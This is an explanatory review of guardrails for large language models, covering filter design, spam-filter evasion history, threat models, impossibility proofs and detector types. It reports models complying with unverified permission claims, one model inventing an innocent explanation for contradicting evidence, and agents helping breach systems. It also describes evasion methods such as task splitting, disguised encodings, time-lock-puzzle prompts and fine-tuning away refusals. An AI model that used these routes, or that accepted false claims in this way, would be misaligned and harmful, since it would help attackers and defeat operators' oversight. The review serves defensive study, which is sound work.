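# Guardrails for large language models: AI-based filtering of inputs and outputs against attackers who adapt

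## What guardrails are and why attack and defence keep adapting

A guardrail for a large language model is a component, separate from the model's training, that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Companies put guardrails around their chatbots because a capable model can write things that break the company's rules or the law, and does not reliably decline when it should. A guardrail's policy is the written statement of what it should block. Some users try to get past the guardrail and change their methods when it changes, so its operator has to keep updating it, as with a spam filter.

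Suppose someone types a chemistry question into a guarded chatbot. An input filter first scores how likely the text is to break the policy. If the score is above a threshold, the user sees a stock refusal and the model never receives the question. Otherwise, the model receives the question and either answers or declines. An output filter then scores the answer, either when it is complete or piece by piece as the model produces it. If that score gets too high, the system withholds the answer or cuts it off partway, and shows the stock refusal.

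When the model can also act (run code, send email), the same check can be applied before the action is carried out. This check also has gaps. According to the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), output filters on code-running systems reduce the risk of direct execution but miss the harmful later effects of valid code.

A request can end in four ways: the input filter blocks it, the model declines it, the output filter blocks the answer, or the user gets the answer. Only the filters are guardrails. The model declines requests because its developer trained it to, and changing that behaviour means training the model again. A guardrail is separate software, which the operator can retrain, replace or switch off without changing the model.

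*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a detector called Jev, counts the four endings separately. With no filter, the model answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from a public list called AdvBench, so its training stopped only about a third of them. With Jev as input filter, it answered 2. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250, and Jev caused 24 of the 27. Ordinary users would probably meet fewer wrongful refusals, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set designed to resemble harmful requests. A determined attacker would probably get more than 2 of the 520 requests answered, since nobody rewrote them to get past Jev.

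### The basic terms

Guardrails can use several kinds of detector. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further, on labelled examples) to mark text as allowed or forbidden under a policy. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the policy in its prompt and has no special training. An activation probe is a small classifier that examines the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, rather than the text itself. An exchange classifier judges an output together with the input that led to it, which matters when the output looks harmless on its own. Operators can also chain detectors into a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more.

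A guard can fail by letting forbidden text through or by blocking permitted text. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formalizes this by defining the policy as a set $B$ of forbidden outputs and a guard as a function $F(u,w)$ that takes a prompt $u$ and an output $w$ and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output the model gives on any prompt, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Either property is easy to get alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive.

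Real detectors have neither property, so people measure how far they fall short. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that a detector flags. The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that the guardrail blocks, rightly or wrongly. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Each use of it needs a note on whether it counts single attempts or the goals behind them, because an attacker who succeeds after fifty failures has still reached the goal.

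A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. A prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model reads them and acts against the user's wishes.

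An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get past it. A static attack set, such as AdvBench, is a fixed list that testers run unchanged. In red-teaming, people or AI attack a system with its owner's authorisation to find its weaknesses.

### The order of moves, worked out on spam

The defender has to move first because a filter must be running before anyone can attack it. A running filter is a fixed rule, so the attacker can look for an input it misses.

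Spam researchers wrote this down as a game long before chatbots. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, start from a filter $C$ and a spam message $x$, and let $W(x,x')$ be what it costs the spammer to change $x$ into $x'$. The spammer then solves

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = \text{legitimate}$$

and sends the altered message if the cost is less than a delivered spam is worth. The asymmetry is visible in the formula. The spammer needs one $x'$ that works. The defender has to choose $C$ so that it catches every $x'$ the spammer can afford, while leaving legitimate mail alone.

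In an experiment on spam filtering, whichever side adapted last had a large advantage. The test used a mailing-list archive with 481 spam messages. A standard filter, which weighs the words in each message, missed 94 of them. A simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter then added up to twenty innocent-looking words to each message, and the filter missed all 481. In a third run, a filter designed to anticipate this tactic missed 93.

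The third result somewhat overstates the defender's advantage, because that filter's designers knew exactly how the spammer would behave and the spammer did not know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy in the add-words case. Words that spammers added became common in spam, so the next filter stopped counting them as signs of honest mail. The spammers then dropped those words, and the filter after that counted them as signs of honest mail again.

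Real spammers cannot look inside the filter, but they can send it test messages. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed that this is often enough to evade it, even though the attacker sees only "spam" or "legitimate" for each message and never reconstructs the whole filter. For a common class of filters that add up a weight for each word, the attacker can provably find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a manageable number of test messages. In the paper's experiments, the disguises never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum.

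A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much test messages help an attacker. For two standard types of filter, the table shows how many added words get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test queries in brackets.

| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
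| Test words, keep the first that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test words, keep the best | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

### What the defender has in return

Defenders can respond to an attack by retraining their filters. In the same experiments, the best word lists cut the amount of spam the two filters blocked by 87% and by more than 99%. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on disguised messages, both blocked about as much as before the attack. Retraining was the only remedy they found effective, though they did not test a new attack on the retrained filters. They "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. This assumption seems crucial, because if spammers are faster, retraining will only block attacks they have already replaced.

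Retraining also gives the attacker a new target: the training data. Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker who controls 1% of the messages in a spam filter's training set can make the filter unusable. A defender who retrains a filter on live traffic therefore has to monitor who supplies that traffic.

The defender can also keep the filter secret. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for Anthropic's Claude models but leaves out certain details to protect the system. The first row of the table suggests that secrecy helps somewhat, since an attacker with no access to the filter needed several times as many words, but the attacker still got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows the old rule of cryptography and assumes that the attacker knows the design. An operator can do both by keeping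 the details secret and testing the filter against people who know them.

A related idea is to make the filter unpredictable. Dritsoula (2017) points out that in most of the security games researchers had solved, the defender's best strategy is to pick its defence at random, although none of those games captured the full problem of filtering. Lowd and Meek were sceptical of having the filter simply give some wrong answers, because an attacker can repeat the query and average out the errors, while the filter makes more mistakes on legitimate mail. Their objection does not obviously apply to choosing at random from several good filters.

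The operator also controls the service. Every test query to a hosted chatbot passes through the operator's machines, usually under an account. The operator can log the queries, notice a long run of near misses, slow the user down or close the account. In the table, an attacker with about 4,000 queries instead of 60,000 or more needs roughly twice as many words. A banned user can open another account, so these measures make the search harder but don't end it. The operator can also replace the filter for everybody at once, at a time the attacker does not choose. The operator loses all of this control if the attacker has a copy of the model on a private computer, because the attacker can then run it without the filter.

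Finally, disguising an attack tends to make it less useful to the attacker. A spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product, and a jailbreak that garbles the question tends to garble the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right when asked plainly, but 49% and 32.3% under two disguises that split up the request and scramble the reply. A defender can therefore make attacks less useful by blocking the disguises that degrade answers least, even if more damaging ones still work. However, because the two disguises differed so much in their effect, the paper infers that attackers can probably find others that degrade answers less.

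### From image detectors to AI attackers

After spam, the contest moved to image recognition. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, make a neural network misclassify it, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Attempts to classify them correctly kept failing, so several groups built detectors to reject them instead, which is the same idea as a guardrail.

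*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors and broke all of them. One caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attack targeted only the unprotected network. When the attack targeted the network and its detector together, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration on average. The search method had changed since the spam filters. The attacker now wrote a formula for "fools the classifier and the detector" and used standard optimisation software to find images that satisfied it. This helped attackers, and it also showed testers that a detection rate measured against people who ignore the detector is a poor guide to how well it works against people who target it.

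Carlini and Wagner also distinguished three kinds of attacker by what they know about the detector: one who is unaware of it, one who knows how it was trained but has no copy, and one who knows everything about it. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot is closest to the second. Such an attacker can train a substitute detector, find inputs that defeat it, and try them on the real one.

Language models were somewhat easier to defend at first, because words, unlike images, can't be changed by tiny amounts, which makes this kind of optimisation harder. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known automated method needs 500 rounds of 512 queries to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. The main developments in attack and defence since 2022 are as follows.

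- August 2022: OpenAI's moderation filter, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sorts text into categories such as hate, violence and self-harm and learns from live traffic. Defenders gained, mostly against rare and varied content, with less attention to people trying to evade the filter.
- From late 2022: developers added protective instructions to their chatbots' prompts, and users wrote instructions that overrode them. Jailbreaks such as "Do Anything Now" spread, and attackers gained.
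- 2023: researchers described prompt injection and published automated searches for jailbreaks. Attackers gained a second way in, through the documents a model reads.
- January 2025: Sharma and colleagues put dedicated input and output classifiers around a model, and paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak. Defenders gained.
- October 2025: Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them in over 90% of test cases. Attackers gained.
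- January 2026: Cunningham and colleagues reported two classes of attack that evade the 2025 classifiers, and answered with an exchange classifier that roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious holes. Defenders gained.
- Also January 2026: the same paper reports that experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for an interim version of the new system. Attackers gained.

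The last item has the weakest evidence on the list. It comes from a footnote that reports "substantial effort" without separating the experts' contribution from the tools'. A few months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people were still more successful than automated search. Together, the two results suggest that at the start of 2026 automation was helping skilled attackers more than replacing them. The models that can drive such a search have improved a good deal since then, so this may already have changed.

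## Deciding whom the guardrail must stop and what it can achieve

Before building a guardrail, an operator has to decide which attackers it should stop. Security engineers record this in a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can see of the system and how much they can spend. The threat model also determines what counts as a failure when someone tests the guardrail.

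### Who attacks, and for what

The attacker may be the user or somebody else. A user who wants a forbidden answer will say whatever helps to get it, so the guardrail can't rely on what users say about themselves. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who often wants an action that would be fine if the user had asked for it. For example, a request to forward last month's invoices is ordinary when the user types it but an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. A filter can't tell these apart from the words alone, so it also needs the text's source.

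The operator also has to decide how much a single failure matters. If a shop's chatbot insults a customer, one screenshot is enough to harm the shop. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs many correct answers, so the operator of a model with that knowledge can worry less about an isolated lapse and more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

These two aims are far apart. Suppose a guardrail stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who wants one answer has about a 50% chance of getting it within 69 attempts. An attacker who needs answers to 20 questions will make about 2,000 attempts on average, but one who finds a universal jailbreak needs only about 20 more queries after finding it. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer attempts.

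Attackers also differ in skill and money. A novice asks plainly or copies a jailbreak from the internet. A persistent amateur has little expertise but will spend weeks trying variations. A funded expert understands how detectors work, can train a substitute detector to practise on, and can pay for computing and fresh accounts. When an expert publishes a jailbreak, every novice who copies it becomes just as effective until the operator fixes the hole.

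### What the attacker can see

Attackers can have three levels of access to a detector:

- **Full knowledge.** The attacker has a copy of the detector and can calculate how each change to the input moves its score.
- **Scores.** The attacker sends inputs and gets back a number, such as the estimated probability that a text is violent. This tells the attacker whether a change helped, even if the verdict stays the same.
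- **Replies only.** The attacker sees an answer or a refusal and nothing else.

Outsiders normally have the lowest level of access to a hosted chatbot and see only its replies. A stock refusal still reveals the filter's decision, and an answer that stops partway reveals roughly where the output filter's score crossed the threshold. Lowd and Meek's experiments with spam filters suggest that yes-or-no decisions can be enough for a patient attacker to get past a filter. A moderation service that returns a number for each category also reveals its scores.

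An open-weight filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is one that anyone can download and inspect in full. If a hosted service runs such a filter unchanged, an attacker can practise on a private copy, where the operator sees no queries, and send only the finished attack to the service. The operator should then plan for an attacker who knows everything about the filter, although the chatbot behind it is still hidden.

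Some services also let customers fine-tune the hosted model, and a customer can use this to weaken the model's refusals. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites a Stanford laboratory's finding that fine-tuning attacks bypassed the built-in protections of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. This is a reason to use a separate guardrail, because fine-tuning the model does not change the filter.

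### What real attackers do

Some of the most direct evidence on attackers' methods comes from logs they left behind. Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of these logs in August 2026. AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record prompts on the machines that run them, and hackers had accidentally exposed such records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

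Talos found that the users in these logs usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others said they were taking part in a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws) or a security competition with practice targets. A few wrote the claim into the assistant's permanent memory, so that it applied to every later session. Talos also saw people split a risky task across several sessions or describe it in neutral words.

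In one case, a man wanted to send test messages to tens of millions of email addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and described the plan as close to phishing. He then said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. Although nobody had verified this claim and the names of the data files contradicted it, the model reversed its assessment entirely and made up an innocent explanation for the names.

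Models refused in several cases, but often too late or to little effect. One user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, got a model to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after it had written the basic tool. Another user got refusals while looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, so he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. His automated agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

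It's hard to know how typical these cases are. Talos describes about ten operations in detail but doesn't give the total number of logs or the share of requests that succeeded. The sample contains only people who left their logs exposed, so it probably underrepresents careful attackers. For one operation, Talos recovered configuration files, tools and output but no conversation. Some users may have been legitimate testers. One had a detailed list of permitted targets from a real bug-bounty programme, and Talos judged him to be an honest researcher.

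Talos also uses "guardrails" for any kind of refusal, and most of the refusals it describes seem to come from the model itself, so the logs are better evidence of how models respond to false claims than of how well separate filters work. The logs also come mainly from coding assistants and hacking, where honest and criminal requests look alike, and what they show might not generalise to chemistry or biology.

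Talos's finding has some outside support. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of Google's threat-intelligence team, reports that attackers used the same kind of cover story, posing as students in a security competition.

Attackers may know clever techniques that don't appear in the logs. People who can get what they want by claiming permission have no reason to try anything harder, so the logs show what attackers do against weak protection. If an operator stops accepting these claims, some attackers will give up and others will switch to better methods. Still, a threat model that includes only elaborate jailbreaks would miss most of what Talos saw. The text of a request cannot prove that its author has permission, so an operator who wants to honour such claims has to check them by other means.

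An attacker's skill mattered a good deal after the model had complied. Novices in the logs ended up with crude tools that they could not repair, while experienced attackers built systems that ran whole operations. The same guardrail failure is therefore more dangerous when the attacker is skilled, and counting failures alone will not show this.

### Does logic rule out a perfect guardrail?

Guardrails often fail in practice, and several researchers have tried to prove that better engineering could never make them perfect. Their proofs rest on quite different assumptions, and some support their conclusions much better than others.

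*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. The peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, presented the work as a mathematical proof that conventional security models can never make AI completely secure against attack.

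The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev starts with the set $\Gamma$ of prompts that a policy forbids. This set is infinite if prompts can have any length, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. He then takes a checker, a program $C(T,p)$ that returns 1 if $p$ is a valid proof of a true statement $T$. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement $T$ about $\Gamma$ such that

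$$C(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The proof uses the statement "every program that prints the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $n$ is a large number. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many $x$ in $\Gamma$. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and print the first $x$ for which the checker returns 1. This program consists of some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For large $n$ the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, but it prints $x$, which contradicts the confirmed statement.

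The proof seems fine for checkers, but it doesn't seem to establish the claim about guardrails. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, and it can do that without any information about program lengths. In fact, the search program in the proof has to pick out the forbidden prompts itself, and Vassilev defines these as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".

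The guard that blocks everything is also a simple counterexample to the theorem, since it follows one finite rule and no prompt gets past it. The theorem does not require a guard to let anything through. A more relevant theorem would be that no guard can block everything forbidden while allowing everything permitted.

Vassilev has a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list with the correct label for each would in principle be a perfect guard. His proof here splits into two cases, and in one of them the statement that the checker fails to confirm is false, so the checker correctly rejects it. The obstacle is the size of such a list, because nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits into a modern model, as Vassilev points out.

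His informal argument is more convincing than the theorem. Language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief. A finite set of rules will probably misjudge some of these cases, and an attacker can look for more ambiguous phrasings. However, this doesn't prove anything about any particular guardrail.

### Harm in harmless pieces

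*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from what a filter can learn by reading text, and gives three reasons why filters that judge the meaning of a model's inputs or outputs must fail.

Rice's theorem implies that a filter can't always decide whether a program requested from a model is malicious. The theorem says that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. It assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice.

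Another reason concerns disguised answers. Suppose a model can apply any reversible code that the user describes, and the output filter sees only the coded answer. Any permitted text could then be the coded form of a forbidden one. If the filter must block everything that might be forbidden under some code the user knows, it has to block every answer or none. In the paper's notation, where $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts up to length $n$ and $P$ is the set of permitted ones,

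$$P \in \{\emptyset, \Sigma^n\}.$$

This result depends on a very demanding standard, under which a weather forecast is suspect because some code might turn it into a recipe. It also assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes, which language models often fail to do, and that the filter cannot see the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result does not cover a filter that considers inputs and outputs together. An exchange classifier does this, so it can detect that the user asked for a code, though it may still fail to determine what the code does.

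The argument that has held up best is about splitting. Let $w$ be a forbidden text. Someone can often break it into permitted pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that says how they fit together:

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

A user can split a harmful task into innocent pieces, request each in a separate conversation, and assemble the results afterwards. A malicious program, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also contain. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would be right to classify each request as innocent, so making it more accurate doesn't help.

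In a real example from Talos's logs, a set of hacking tools called Hephaestus divided its work among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent had the whole plan. Talos found that the tools' operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. It saw little or no sign that any model refused.

However, splitting a request works only for someone who already knows how the pieces fit together. In the extreme case, a user could ask for single letters, but would need to know the forbidden text already to put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues recognise this and say that the practical risk has to be judged case by case. Splitting probably helps experts much more than novices, who need the plan at least as much as the pieces. A model may also supply the plan if the outline looks harmless enough.

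The argument also assumes that the filter checks each conversation separately. An operator can instead keep a record for each account and look for pieces that belong together. This makes splitting harder but doesn't prevent it, because the user can spread the pieces over several accounts or ask another company's model for some of them.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the problem as computer security and rely less on judging text. They recommend access control, which means deciding in advance what each user or source of text may reach, whatever the text says. An agent that reads email from strangers might have no permission to send files, so an injected instruction that gets past every filter can do less damage. Access control helps less against a user who only wants harmful information, because the answer itself is the harm.

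### Filters weaker than the model

The most careful of the three impossibility arguments is about computing power. Input filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because they have to run quickly and use little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap can make a filter fail.

Their proof needs several assumptions. The filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through, which excludes the guard that blocks everything. Finally, time-lock puzzles must exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them in parallel. A standard example is to calculate

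$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Whoever knows the primes has a shortcut. Everybody else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row.

The attacker in the proof locks a forbidden request in such a puzzle, choosing $t$ so that the model can solve it and the filter can't. The attacker then uses the puzzle to make the random choices of wording in an otherwise ordinary prompt, so the result looks the same to the filter as a harmless prompt. Ball and colleagues conclude that for some models, no filter of this kind can separate the attacker's prompts from harmless ones.

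The theorem covers only some models, and the one in its proof has special instructions to recover the puzzle, solve it and obey what it finds inside. The theorem shows that for every honest model, one could build a treacherous version that the filter fails to contain. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes of a lecture by Gluch at MIT, says explicitly that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already open to attack.

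Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people dismissed until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. They also argue, in the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, whatever is inside it. This second reply is strong for an operator such as a regulator who has to contain somebody else's untrusted model, but weaker for a company guarding a model it has trained and can inspect.

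In small experiments added to the conference version, two public filters let through a sizeable share of known jailbreaks, and usually more when the prompts needed some decoding. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a related demonstration in which other researchers exploited the same gap in several commercial chatbots. These results show that the gap matters in practice, but not that it always defeats a filter. A filter can fail because it is small or badly trained, which an operator can fix without contradicting the theorem.

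One response is to use a filter as strong as the model. The theorem does not exclude this, but Marinov and Fitzgerald list the difficulties. If such a filter is trustworthy, it could replace the model, and if it isn't, someone has to make sure it works as intended, and attackers might be able to fool it directly. The first difficulty matters less for an ordinary company, since a detector trained to label text may be unable to do the model's job. The main objection is often cost. A cascade reduces the cost but does not by itself avoid the theorem's limits, because its cheap first detector determines which prompts reach the expensive one.

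Another response is to monitor the model's internals, since the theorem covers only filters without access to them. An activation probe reads those internals and could in principle detect a forbidden request after the model has uncovered it. Whether real probes do this reliably is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem on the limits of output filters, which see the answer after the model has decoded the request. It holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, but it assumes that nobody can tell from the answer, in any reasonable time, whether it is harmful. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They accept that if harm is easy to recognise in an answer, an output filter is easy to build. A plain recipe for a nerve agent would be much easier to recognise than their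 business plan, so the theorem seems to apply little to the most familiar use of output filters.

Marinov and Fitzgerald also discuss a more hopeful result, in which a classifier is allowed to abstain. It does so when it finds two rules that agree on all its training examples but disagree on the new input. Under certain conditions, this classifier rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, and on hostile ones it nearly always either answers correctly or abstains. The main condition is that the correct rule belongs to a limited family that the designer has chosen in advance. Nobody knows such a family for "harmful text", so the guarantee does not carry over directly to guardrails. The idea is still useful because a guardrail can pass uncertain cases to a stronger detector or a person.

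### Raising the cost of an attack

Even where these proofs succeed, they show only that an attack exists, not how long it takes to find one. A lock with a four-digit code and a lock with a forty-digit code can both be opened by the right combination, but the second combination takes far longer to guess. Vassilev notes that his own theorem gives no method for finding the prompt. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack gets through. The aim, as Help Net Security quotes him, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

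This makes the attacker's cost the natural measure of success. Let $c$ be what it costs an attacker to get what they want from the guarded model, including time, computing, lost accounts and answers spoiled by disguise. Let $v$ be what the result is worth to them, and $a$ the cost of getting something equally good elsewhere. A rational attacker goes through the guardrail only if

$$c < \min(v, a).$$

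Dalvi and colleagues used the same condition on $v$ for spam. The condition on $a$ matters because a guardrail protects only one model. The man who attacked Telegram apps had an uncensored model available, so $a$ was low, and stricter refusals by his first model would only have sent him to the uncensored one sooner. A guardrail does more good where the protected model can do something that freely available models can't. This advantage shrinks as those models improve, so an operator should periodically reconsider which topics are worth guarding.

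Raising $c$ also has a downside for the defender, because stricter filters block more honest users. This is particularly awkward in security. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos's Nick Biasini says he finds it hard to see a path forward, because legitimate testers and criminals want the same things from a model. He adds that someone in the middle of responding to an attack can't have a model refusing to help.

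Besides the effort needed to find an attack, operators have to consider how long it stays useful. If an expert spends a month on a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the next thousand attackers can use it with almost no effort. An operator who notices and retrains within a day loses much less than one who takes half a year. Testers can estimate the effort by recording how many hours or queries skilled people need to break a system. How long the attack stays useful depends on how quickly the operator finds out about it.

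A threat model should end with a testable target. For a hosted model with extensive knowledge of dangerous chemistry, the target might be that a persistent amateur who sees only the model's replies needs at least several months to find a universal jailbreak, and that the operator can block it within days. For a shop whose chatbot can at worst embarrass it, a reasonable target could be that finding a jailbreak takes an afternoon.

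## Choosing a detector, and why defenders use AI for it

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden words and patterns. It costs almost nothing to run, anyone can read it, and the same input always gets the same result. But it fails quickly against an attacker who adapts, so operators turn to detectors that learn from examples or reason about a written policy. These differ considerably in price, speed and what they tend to miss.

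### Why fixed rules fail

A fixed rule matches a particular string of characters, but a user can ask for the same thing in many ways. If a sentence has ten places where the writer can choose among five equivalent words, it has $5^{10}$ versions, or nearly ten million, not counting translations or versions framed as a story. Cloudflare, a network company that sells a firewall for chatbots, contrasts chatbots with ordinary banking sites, which accept a short list of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer. A defender can write a rule for each of those operations, but a chatbot accepts any text.

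People would recognise most of these versions, but there is too much traffic for them to read. 钛媒体's *赛博无间道*, a 2026 article from a Chinese technology site, cites a specialist at the network-security company NSFOCUS who says that automated systems there raise around a million alerts a day, and that perhaps 0.01% of these, or about 100, are real attacks. At thirty seconds per alert, a reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours to get through one day's alerts.

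Policies change too. An operator may launch a product for children, enter a country with different laws or discover a new kind of misuse, and somebody then has to rewrite the list by hand.

Finally, attackers now use machines to write their attacks. The same article describes malicious software that rewrites its own code, so that no two copies share the fragment a rule would match. It also claims that the average time for a complete attack fell from nine days in 2021 to under half an hour in 2025, but it doesn't name the research behind these figures. The figures are for break-ins to computer networks, which differ from attacks on chatbots, but the rewriting technique seems to carry over because a language model can paraphrase a blocked request a thousand times for very little money.

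The arguments against fixed rules favor detectors that learn from examples, but such a detector doesn't have to be a large language model. How large it should be is a separate question. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked also learned from examples, and they only added up weights for words.

### AI against AI

Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that many executives, researchers and security professionals want to use AI throughout the defence, to help write guardrails, investigate and stop rogue agents, and secure systems. They want this mainly because people can't imagine every way a model might misbehave. One executive compared the task to keeping a teenager in at night, where the parents forbid the doors, the garage and the windows but don't foresee that the teenager will build a bulldozer and drive it through the wall.

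This is a good argument against lists, but it also applies to AI detectors. A detector trained on known kinds of attack might also miss a new kind. Whether it does depends on how well it generalises, which can only be found out by testing it.

Bomey and Sabin also report some doubts. Every model that watches another needs its own computing power, some security teams are already overwhelmed by the choice of products, and people still have to decide what the defence is for. Some of the optimism comes from companies with products to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just announced a platform for monitoring AI agents when he said that "we all need to hope that it's an engineering problem". In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the engineer Jeff Crume is more pessimistic about safeguards in general. He thinks that "we're fighting a losing battle and always will be on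 this front", but says it is still worth fighting.

The Chinese security industry has a slogan for the same idea, 以模制模, "use models to control models". 古 (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战*, reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, used it at a forum in Tianjin on 29 May 2025. He defined it as using large models built for security to solve the security problems of large models. Zhou may not have invented the phrase then, and he already held the view in 2024. Ma (2024), in *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*, reports his opinion that traditional methods could not cope with AI-enhanced threats and that defenders had to use AI.

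By September 2026, the company was writing the slogan as 以模治模, which sounds the same but means roughly "use models to govern models". 雷 (2026), in *大模型安全测评不能只凭 “聪不聪明”*, describes 360's guard product as an "examiner" that looks for risks before a model's launch and a "gatekeeper" that blocks attacks afterwards. The company also warns that a model needs new tests whenever its version, prompts or tools change, and that finance, medicine and government need different standards. This advice seems sensible, but 360 sells the product and neither news report gives a measured result, so the slogan is better evidence of what the industry is building than of how well it works.

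### Pattern rules

A pattern rule searches the characters of a text for a pattern and blocks the text if it finds a match. The pattern can be a single word or a regular expression, which is a formula for a family of strings, such as "sixteen digits, possibly with spaces between them". The check takes a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

Rules remain useful where the forbidden content has a fixed form. Cloudflare uses managed rules to find credit card numbers and API keys (the passwords that programs use to identify themselves) in a model's answers. Card numbers contain a check digit, so a rule can reject most random strings of digits. An AI detector would cost more to run for this task and would probably do worse.

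Rules most often miss the content they target when it appears in another form, such as a number written out in words. They also produce false alarms when a forbidden word has an innocent meaning, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process.

### Small text classifiers

A small text classifier reads the whole text and returns a probability that it belongs to a forbidden class. Many of these classifiers descend from BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, which turns a text into a list of numbers and doesn't write anything. If $h$ is that list, the last step is usually

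$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where training has set the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

A current example is Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which *AprielGuard* (2025) describes as a lightweight classifier for prompt injections and jailbreaks. It has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a hundredth as many as a typical guard model. It needs only one pass through the network to classify a message, so running it on every message is practical.

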